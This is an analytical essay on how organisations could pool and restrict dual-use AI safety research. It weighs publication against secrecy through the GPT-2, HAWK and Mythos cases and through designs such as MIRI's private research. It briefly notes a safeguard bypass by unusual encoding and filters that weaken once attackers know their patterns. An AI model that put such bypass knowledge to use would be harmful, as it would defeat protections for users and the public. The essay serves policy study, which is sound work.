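# Organising shared nonprofit research on dual-use AI safety when results cannot be published openly

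## What is dual-use AI safety research, and why would organisations pool it?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to make artificial intelligence systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks" (Delaney, Guest and Williams, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of the work, but universities, nonprofits and government institutes also take part.

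Researchers can publish much AI safety research without much worry, including, according to Delaney and colleagues, studies of a model's internal workings. Other projects produce dual-use results, which are findings, methods, datasets or models that can be used both to protect and to harm. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) defines dual use more broadly than writers who reserve the term for intentional harmful reuse. The broader definition suits safety research better because some of the harm needs no ill intent. A dual-use result can carry an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Its holders may then treat it as a restricted result, which they do not publish in full but may share with named people or organisations.

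### Four kinds of dual-use result

The clearest examples are evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. To learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers need questions about making weapons, along with the correct answers. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, observed that publishing a bioterrorism test in the usual way would give the world an "FAQ" on the subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They judged that a dataset of truly sensitive information would make attackers more capable, so they wrote several thousand proxy questions on knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of the dangerous material. This makes the test less precise, because a high score does not show that the model could combine the steps, although a low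 score suggests that it lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add a less obvious hazard, which is that anyone who wants to build a model with a dangerous ability can use a numerical test of that ability to measure progress.

Knowledge of weaknesses in safeguards, the measures that stop a model from being misused or acting harmfully, is also dual-use. Researchers probe safeguards for requests that get past them. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that gave dangerous instructions when the request arrived in an unusual encoding, a flaw found only after release. The developer needs the details of such a flaw to fix it, but an attacker can use the same details until the developer does so, or against another company's model that has the same flaw.

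Some defensive methods work less well once attackers know them. For example, a filter that looks for suspicious patterns of requests will catch fewer people who have read a list of the patterns. Delaney and colleagues accept this as a good reason for companies to leave some safety work unpublished. Disclosing such a method is hazardous for as long as the defence stays in use, whereas knowledge of a weakness loses most of its danger once every affected developer has fixed it. Computer-security specialists have long distrusted defences that depend on secrecy, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports overwhelming support among them for research on dual-use tools, since defenders learn what harm a tool can do by studying it. Their doubts are about how much secrecy helps. If a defence fails as soon as its design leaks, secrecy does little more than delay attackers, though the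 delay may matter a great deal where nobody has a stronger defence to offer.

Some safety methods also make models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training shifts the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed RLHF for safety, to get systems to act as people want. As Delaney and colleagues note, it also made the systems respond more helpfully to users, which is what customers pay for. Bucknall and colleagues class RLHF among techniques with "capability externalities", and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) calls the wider problem "safety-capability entanglement".

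Critics and defenders of RLHF still disagree about how much it sped up the industry. Critics credit it with much of ChatGPT's commercial success and the race that followed. Defenders reply that companies would have adopted it soon anyway, that ordinary training on good sample dialogues achieves much of the same effect, and that researchers would have struggled to study harder safety problems without first solving this one.

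The RLHF example matters for pooled research because the concern is about different readers. Dangerous test questions, weaknesses in safeguards and fragile defences are hazardous mainly if attackers get them, and sharing them only among vetted organisations can keep most attackers out. A method that makes models more capable is hazardous, if at all, when a rival developer or government gets it, and a consortium of frontier developers would give it to the companies best placed to use it.

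### Why no developer pays alone

A public good is something that everyone can use and that one party can use without leaving less for others. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate as one example, and published safety research comes close to being another. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private actors invest less in ideas than society would prefer because others can copy them. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies this argument to AI safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research tends to need funding up front, while much of the benefit goes to firms that paid nothing.

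In an invented example, a project costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of five developers. The developers who pay split the cost equally, and they can either publish the result or share it only among themselves.

| Developers who pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Gain to a non-payer, result published | Gain to a non-payer, result restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −70 | 30 | 0 |
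| 3 | 33.3 | −3.3 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | n/a | n/a |

No developer will pay alone, since it would spend 100 to gain 30. If all five contribute 20, each comes out 10 ahead and the group gains 50. But if the payers plan to publish, any one developer does better by letting the other four pay, which economists call free-riding, because it then gains 30 instead of 10. Four payers would still make a small profit, but three would make a loss. Every developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and a project that would benefit all of them may never begin.

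However, a developer that valued the project at 120 would pay for it alone and let the others benefit. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, suggest that powerful states might sometimes provide AI safety in this way.

The pattern of published research fits the theory but cannot prove it. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one concerned better use of human feedback, where safety and commercial usefulness overlap most. None dealt specifically with the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and only one deliberately built misbehaving models to study them. Delaney and colleagues expected both areas to move slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. Their count stops in mid-2024 and leaves out unpublished work, so it cannot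 fully distinguish topics the companies neglected from topics they studied in secret.

Pooling research lets organisations split the cost, but it also has other benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing reveals problems a single company's own checks miss, and that shared methods save companies from repeating one another's work. The Singapore Consensus compares such cooperation to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on aviation safety information.

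Companies have begun to act on this reasoning. In February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, OpenAI and Microsoft joined Anthropic and other backers of a British government programme that had £27 million for some 60 research projects. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a safety standards body of their own. Pooled projects can still run late. Bucknall and colleagues cite the ITER fusion project as a case of rivals sharing a cost too large for any one of them, and note that it is nine years behind schedule.

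### What changes when the partners restrict the result

A restricted result is closer to a club good, which many can use at once but which non-members can be prevented from using. As the last column of the table shows, a developer that refuses to pay now gets 0 rather than the 10 it would get by joining, so it joins.

The remedy is partial, because some of the value reaches non-members however tightly the members hold the result. If the project makes an AI-assisted attack less likely, everyone is safer, including a developer that stayed out. Suppose this benefit is worth *s* to each developer. A developer that leaves the other four to fund the project still gets *s*, so it will join only if *s* is below 10, a third of the project's full value to it. Non-members get little of the value of a test that a company must run on its own models, but nearly all the value of general protection against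 attacks. Blomquist and colleagues draw a similar line between safety, from which nobody can be excluded, and the tools that produce it, which their owners can keep to themselves.

Restriction also excludes outsiders who could benefit from the result, a loss that the table leaves out. If twenty universities and small companies would each gain 2 from the result, excluding them loses 40 in benefits, although including them would add nothing to the project's cost. Li and colleagues made this complaint about the private tests of their day, which they thought limited scientific work on measuring and reducing misuse. When a result is dangerous, restriction is meant to exclude some people. But members also have a commercial reason to keep a useful result from competitors, and an outsider who is refused access can't easily tell which reason applies.

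A club of developers also doesn't count the benefits to people outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little incentive to invest in preventing them. If the project were worth only 15 to each of the five developers but 200 to the public, the developers would value it at 75 and decline to spend 100 on it. The project would then need money from outside the industry.

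### Why the work takes years, and why a nonprofit might host it

A test of dangerous abilities starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, because questions leak and models improve until nearly all of them score too well for the test to tell them apart. The Singapore Consensus calls for evaluations that are kept secure and maintained so that developers cannot game them. Threats also change. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of prompts that measures whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, comes with a public tracker of frontier models' behaviour over time. A single round of testing could not show whether safeguards were getting better or worse.

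Trust may be the slowest part of shared research to build. A partner, meaning an organisation that contributes money, staff, computing power or results to the research, takes a risk whenever it hands over something sensitive. A careless or dishonest recipient loses little by breaking the terms of a one-off project, but in an exchange that continues for years it loses everything it would have received later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that safety cooperation needs commitment over years or decades, which is longer than the horizons of politics. Its example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to share safety details of powerful models with the government until President Trump rescinded it.

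These demands explain much of the interest in nonprofit hosts. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, and if it sells no models of its own, a company can give it a sensitive result without handing that result to a competitor. It can take government and philanthropic money for work that benefits the public more than the partners. It can also outlast a change of government or company strategy. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories partly for such reasons.

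The evidence that the form works is weaker than the reasoning for it. Felstead's main example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It supports independent research through a fund, and its members share information under a voluntary arrangement, but few details of this sharing are public. Felstead expects deeper technical exchange to come from direct agreements between companies.

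### A hypothetical case: the 400-question test

Suppose five partners build a test of 400 questions, with answers, to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons. Publishing it would make the test unreliable, because the questions and answers would end up in the text developers use to train models. A model that had seen the answers would score well without the underlying ability, and a developer that wanted to look safe could train its model to fail those questions. Publication would also give attackers expert answers to practical problems.

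The case is close to existing practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a virology test of 279 questions. It also uses 100 text-only questions, in a version dated July 2026, from another test on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes between public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities, and private tests of high-risk abilities. Participants in the study for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had to agree not to share the questions outside the study.

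If all 400 questions were kept private, outsiders could not interpret the scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) finds this problem in Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4 model, which gave results for a private 33-question test on biological weapons but only briefly described the test's contents. The paper suggests publishing one representative question, with any dangerous detail removed, and keeping the rest private.

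## When should a safety result be kept back?

The 400-question test is an easy case because publishing it would both help attackers and ruin the test. Most dual-use results are harder to judge. A paper on a new weakness becomes available at the same time to people who could fix the weakness and people who could exploit it, so the partners have to estimate which group will gain more.

### The case for publishing

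When leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argued in *Career Update* (2025) that the study of flaws in machine learning should be "open by default". Carlini thinks the field has much left to learn and little time, so no single organisation can work everything out alone.

Publication also exposes mistakes. In June 2026 four cryptographers posted a paper on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. They argued that, if four unproven assumptions held, an attacker could recover HAWK's secret keys so efficiently that longer keys would offer little protection. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending about two days trying to build the attack with commercial AI models and finding that one of the assumptions failed. Saarinen published the refutation ten days after the paper appeared,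 and one of the cryptographers later accepted that the assumption was wrong. If they had shown the paper only to a few trusted partners, it would have been much less likely to reach someone who would do that work.

Defenders can also act sooner when they hear of a flaw. Google Cloud says its security researchers found and fixed unknown vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, its service for building and running AI models. They then found similar weaknesses at another large cloud provider and reported them. A private report like this protects the companies that researchers think to contact, but a published account can also reach companies they don't know about.

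Other advocates of openness worry about who holds the knowledge. Saarinen compares the limits that American AI companies place on cryptography research with the US government's attempts to control the spread of cryptography in the 1990s, and wants powerful open models for the field. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to the general public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that Anthropic was in effect deciding alone which critical systems to defend first. If the company overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision would suffer the consequences.

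### The case for restraint

The simplest argument for keeping a result back is that partners who wait can still publish later, but publication cannot be undone. OpenAI showed similar caution in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible prose, but withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news articles.

Some knowledge also helps attackers far more than defenders, however many defenders read it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives examples from outside AI. Research on how to make a virus does less to protect the public if scientists cannot vaccinate against that virus, as is still true of HIV. In the 1960s, a paper on centrifuges for enriching uranium would have helped a country build a nuclear bomb without helping its neighbour build better bunkers.

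The two camps are closer than these examples suggest. Carlini's "by default" allows exceptions, and Shevlane and Dafoe think the vast majority of research benefits society. The camps disagree about how to recognise an exception.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a result would, on balance, increase or reduce the harm from deliberate misuse. They compare how much attackers and defenders would each gain from the publication, beyond what they would have known anyway.

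Judging how much a publication would help attackers starts with estimating whether they would obtain the knowledge without it. They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same thing, so holding back would achieve nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group in a field could use it to excuse itself. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

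The next step is to estimate whether attackers could use the result. They would have to find it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useful only to people who already have money, equipment and related skills. The estimate also covers defensive work that attackers could adapt.

These two steps imply that publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps highly skilled people who narrowly missed it themselves, code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who could not afford the training.

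How much publication helps defenders also depends first on what they already know. A warning about an obvious form of misuse adds little, but a warning about one hidden flaw among many can be valuable. The next questions are how many more people would work on a remedy after publication, whether an effective remedy exists, and whether it could spread. A website's owner can correct its code in one place, while a flaw in a common type of lock stays dangerous until building owners everywhere pay to replace their locks.

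The greater the possible harm, the more the outcome of this comparison matters, whichever way it goes. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend repeating the comparison for several forms of release. A team could publish the insight without the code, put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those, or circulate the material only among scientists. For a consortium, this means choosing a disclosure level, a category that determines who may see a result.

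The framework covers only security, not economic growth, scientific progress or public oversight of laboratories, so a result could do some net harm to security and still deserve publication. It also lists factors without weighting them, so two partners could agree on every fact about a result and still disagree about releasing it. A consortium therefore also needs a procedure for deciding.

### Why the habits of computer security may mislead

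People who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker, allow time for a repair and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think this practice often makes sense for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding software flaws themselves, so keeping them secret gives less protection.

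Many misuses of AI lack these features because they exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detection is an imperfect substitute for a patch, because a company might have to monitor calls, pay for a lot of computing and put up with false alarms about genuine callers. Detectors can also become less effective. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that others could study such articles. The team found that the articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless it retrained the detector on many of them.

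Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They noticed that both sides of the AI debate were using terms and ideas from software disclosure, including the idea that secrecy never works, without checking whether the assumptions behind them held for AI.

Their examples from 2020 are mostly about fake text and speech, and not all dual-use safety results resemble these. A request that gets past a model's safeguards is fairly close to a software flaw, because the developer can fix a model that runs on its own servers and protect every user at once, though it cannot do this for a model that people have already downloaded. The answers to a test on biological weapons are closer to the virus research, since publishing them would give defenders nothing to patch.

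### Two cases: GPT-2 and HAWK

OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 a "staged release" and described it as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. It published larger versions over the following months and the largest in November 2019. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own copy to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a similar model, he said that such models were dangerous and that defenders therefore needed access.

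The students' copy showed that OpenAI could not keep GPT-2 from skilled people. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many attackers have less talent and computing power than a well-funded state. But publication also offered defenders little, because the large platforms that would have to deal with fake text employed many AI researchers and could have reached the same insights, and the public had no patch to install. The delay therefore probably had a modest effect in either direction.

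Critics also said at the time that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful in a disinformation campaign. Later models, including Grover, began to remove that limit by accepting a headline or other instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason to judge a line of research by what it is likely to lead to rather than by the weaknesses of the first paper.

In a survey of 524 people who had published at the leading AI conferences, a strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for possible harms before releasing it. The survey was published in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to current opinion.

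In July 2026 Anthropic faced a decision with a very different balance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was choosing signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers, and in May its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026) had listed HAWK as one of the remaining candidates. HAWK disguises a highly regular lattice, which is a grid of points in many dimensions. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that anyone who found a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could recover the secret key by solving a problem of about half the original dimension, but they had not found a symmetry that worked against HAWK.

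Claude Mythos Preview found a key-recovery attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing charges, and that the lead researcher was not an expert in lattices. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes the attack and proves the reduction in its title without relying on unproven assumptions. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a target, the attack cut the expected work from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to break, but with a much smaller security margin.

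Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. It published the attack on 28 July, along with code. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code attacks only HAWK-256 and rejects the larger versions. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, because the obvious repairs, such as doubling the size of its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

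| | Typical software flaw | GPT-2 (2019) | HAWK (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Skilled ones could; two students did | Probably, since other researchers were close |
| Could they do harm with it at once? | Often | Yes, by producing text in bulk | No, because nobody relied on HAWK |
| What would defenders gain? | Details they need for a patch | Some help with building detectors | A reason to drop or redesign the scheme |
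| Could a remedy spread? | Yes, by automatic update | Only if readers changed their habits | Yes, the designers could withdraw it |

Almost every factor favoured publishing the HAWK attack. NIST runs its contest so that experts will find flaws before anyone depends on a scheme, and Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the timing was nearly ideal because the world is only now moving to new algorithms. HAWK is therefore a weak precedent for harder cases. If a model found a practical attack on a signature scheme that banks already use, publishing it would let attackers use it at once. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* points out that companies replace such systems slowly and would have to change some equipment by hand. Anthropic left open what researchers should do in that situation and asked universities, governments and industry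 to help answer the question.

### What changes when a model can find the result again

Withholding a result protects people only until an attacker finds it independently, and capable AI models may greatly shorten that time. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how a graduate student and a pair of professors separately gave the same OpenAI model a question in quantum cryptography, then submitted papers proving the same result about three hours apart. The student and one of the professors had heard a speaker pose the question earlier that month, so the two efforts had a common starting point. Even so, the episode suggests that once a good question is circulating, several people may soon have the answer.

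Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a cryptographic method, provides similar evidence. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. If Anthropic had kept its attack secret, someone else would probably have found a similar one soon.

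Tests on software flaws are less clear. After Anthropic showed what Mythos Preview could do, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that the security company AISLE had given snippets of the affected code to eight other models, and that all eight caught one of the best-known bugs. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes at least partly reproducing several of the findings. But Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that no model found the flaw correctly when given the whole file, and that none did so reliably when given only the relevant function. The models succeeded reliably after the testers described how the vulnerability worked. All three companies sell security products, so they have an interest in how people read the results.

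Semgrep's finding matters to partners who hope to publish part of a result, because a notice that a flaw exists in a particular function may save an attacker most of the search even if it omits every technical detail. The advantage of a restricted model may also be brief. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, May 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos.

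Partners should not publish a result just because a model could rediscover it. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that attackers who have the result cause 100 units of harm if defenders lack it, and that defenders who also have it can prevent a fixed share of that harm. If the partners publish, both groups have the result. If they withhold it, each group has some chance of finding it independently.

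| Share of harm defenders can prevent | Chance attackers find it | Chance defenders find it | Expected harm if published | Expected harm if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 10 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 10 | 22.4 |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 70 | 9.7 |
| 30% | 80% | 80% | 70 | 60.8 |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 70 | 75.2 |

When a good remedy exists and the result is easy to rediscover, the case for publishing is strong, as the first two rows show. When the remedy is poor, withholding causes less harm even if attackers and defenders each have an 80% chance of finding the result. With a poor remedy, publishing causes less harm only in the last row, where attackers are much more likely than defenders to find the result. Partners therefore have to ask who else is looking, and whether the defenders' models are as good as the attackers'. They could also share the result privately with the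 defenders, which would raise the defenders' chance of having it to 100% without helping attackers. In the last row, that would cut the expected harm from 75.2 to 56.

The calculation leaves out time, and a few months' delay can matter. If defenders need three months to repair a system and attackers need four to rediscover the flaw, keeping the flaw secret for those three months prevents the harm, even though attackers are certain to rediscover it.

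### Should some interpretability research be closed?

Some supporters of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, expect that publishing it will not always be safe. They argue that people who understand how a model works will eventually see how to build a better one, and that this could happen before interpretability has made AI safe. On this view, researchers who find something that would significantly advance capabilities should keep it among themselves.

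The people who make this argument concede that the field is probably not close to such findings yet, and that it needs to grow, which is harder if newcomers cannot read its results. They also say that anyone who wants less published should start with research aimed solely at making models more capable, much of which appears openly. They accept that open publication could in principle both speed up AI and improve the odds of a good outcome, but doubt that it does in practice.

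Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also suggests that secrecy would delay rival developers, the readers to worry about here, less than it would delay a small criminal group. Rival developers have large research staffs and are among the people most likely to reach the same insight unaided. Secrecy would also require researchers to recognise, before publishing, which findings about a model's workings will matter for capabilities, and the history of RLHF shows how hard that is to judge even afterwards.

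As a remedy, supporters of closure propose a network across organisations whose members share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Dual-use safety research might need a consortium much like this. The promise is its weak point, because a researcher at a frontier developer who learns a useful fact about models cannot forget it when advising colleagues on the next model, and outsiders would struggle to show where an improvement came from.

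### What withholding costs

Felstead hoped that sharing would prevent duplicated work. Some duplication is useful, because a second team with a different method can catch the first team's errors. But a team that doesn't know about the earlier work cannot choose which experiments are worth repeating, and it may spend months on an approach that a competitor has already abandoned.

Keeping a result back does more harm when the method works and rivals never adopt it. If one company develops a better way to stop its models from helping with an attack, an attacker can turn to a company that lacks it. The public then remains exposed, even though the first company's customers have a safer product. The problem is likely to be worst for methods that are also commercially valuable, such as techniques for supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check.

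Critics call it "safety hoarding" when a company keeps back safety work for commercial gain. There is a parallel in autonomous vehicles, where companies seldom share crash data. Researchers who studied the reasons in 2025 found that the companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside the AI companies can measure how much work is duplicated or how many methods go unshared, because the evidence would be in the unpublished work.

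### What developers keep back, and why

The most detailed public account concerns Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former scientists, that the company had made it harder for researchers to publish. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing Google's 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

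Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds, from the same report, that the company held back work showing Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind answered that it follows a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities.

These four accounts are weaker evidence than they seem, because all of them repeat one newspaper article. As reported, the embargo also covered strategic papers on generative AI in general, so it does not show how much safety research the company delayed. Carlini gives an independent, first-hand account of getting papers approved at DeepMind becoming considerably harder over several years, in a field that is plainly part of safety. Carlini blamed the company's leadership but chose not to publish the details, and was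 leaving for a competitor.

The evidence on the other large developers is thinner. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. People who have worked there disagree about how free they were to publish, and at least one found it harder to publish on a problem without also offering a solution. Carlini expected Anthropic to treat safety as research to publish, not as a competitive advantage, but admitted he had received special assurances. Other Anthropic staff say the company generally lets them publish, though it weighs the benefits against the risk of misuse, the commercial cost and the effort of writing.

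The effort of writing up results may explain more of the unpublished research than secrecy does. Turning an internal experiment into a paper takes weeks, and many results are too small to justify it. All three companies have also published substantial safety research, including a joint warning in 2025 that developers might lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Even if someone could count the missing papers, the total would overstate how many the companies had deliberately withheld.

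It is still sometimes possible to tell whether a company is withholding a paper for commercial reasons or because of an information hazard. A paper showing that the company's model scores badly on an ordinary test is of little use to attackers, so a company that suppresses it is probably protecting its reputation. If a paper describes a flaw in a rival's model, security is a reason to delay it only until the rival repairs the flaw. A fixed six-month delay fits a commercial motive better than a security one, since a delay for security would depend on how long the repair takes. But a company might also choose a fixed period because it is easier to administer.

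When several developers' models share a flaw, a good test of a developer's motive for withholding it is whether it will tell the others in confidence. A company that worries only about attackers has good reason to tell a competitor whose model has the same flaw, so a company that refuses probably has another motive. This test works less well for methods that make models more capable. A developer that withholds such a method may sincerely fear speeding up a race, but withholding it also protects the developer's lead.

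## Which ways of organising the work have been proposed or tried?

A private warning to a competitor can deal with a flaw that someone has already found, but a research programme that runs for years also needs a host, staff and a rule about who may read its results.

People have proposed or tried four main designs. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, began keeping most of its research private. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, planned a secure nonprofit that would leave much of its work unpublished. Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories that would share results with one another. Others want governments to found a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva.

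The table compares the four designs. In it, "single failure" means one event that is enough to ruin the whole project, such as a leak, a director's bad decision or the loss of a funder.

| Design | Host | Who sees the results | Protection against a single failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private nonprofit (MIRI) | One existing nonprofit | Its own staff, unless it decides otherwise | Little | Its main private project largely failed by 2020 |
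| Secure nonprofit with state money (ARIA) | One British nonprofit | Its own staff and chosen partners | A board, strong security and some outside money, but one site | ARIA cancelled the plan before choosing a host |
| Network of nonprofits (Bengio) | Laboratories in several democracies | All the laboratories in the network | The other laboratories carry on | Nobody has built it |
| Joint laboratory (CERN model) | An organisation owned by its member states | Everyone, under CERN's own treaty | Many funders, but usually one site | No such laboratory does restricted AI safety research |

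### MIRI: one nonprofit working in private

MIRI studies how people could keep control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". The institute would release results only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen.

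One of Soares's reasons concerned information hazards. MIRI was trying to make vague ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal, clear enough to reason about, and Soares thought it very hard to predict what else such clarity would make possible. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large an error can be. It does not make computers faster, so spreading it carries no risk of speeding up AI. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. MIRI would want everyone to have a theory of safe AI that resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing one that resembled probability theory might help others to build more capable systems. Finding out which kind a theory was could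 take years, so Soares was prepared for very long delays.

MIRI's researchers also said that the prospect of publication made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a lengthy process. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether to release it more widely. Other closed research groups might see the same benefit, but the evidence comes from the impressions of people who had chosen the policy.

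The remaining reasons apply equally to harmless results. Explaining early work takes time, and Soares thought outsiders would gain little from it. He compared it to Michael Faraday's journals on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations. Because MIRI put most of its work under one rule, an outsider could not tell whether it considered a missing result hazardous or had not written it up.

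One researcher on a private project with Soares said the team worried that sharing its ideas might carry a 15% chance of greatly advancing AI capabilities, whether or not the project succeeded. If success is worth 100 and such an advance does 50 units of harm (both invented values), a project with a 10% chance of success has an expected value of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 when its ideas are shared, so it is just worth doing. With a 1% chance of success, the value is 1 − 7.5 = −6.5, and the team should work in private or stop. The researcher added that people can hardly tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in this kind of work. The researcher also wanted the project to become less private as it went on, because by then the team had definite research directions and could get feedback by sharing only those.

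Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get advice from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved support. Safety researchers elsewhere would lose insights they could have built on. Soares nevertheless predicted that the research would go significantly faster overall.

Within months, keeping research private had also made MIRI's progress harder to judge. Scott Garrabrant, who led part of MIRI's research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each of five areas in 2018. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the published work fell short of his prediction in three areas and matched it in two. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had achieved less or only published less. MIRI made no predictions for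 the following year because it could not foresee what it would disclose.

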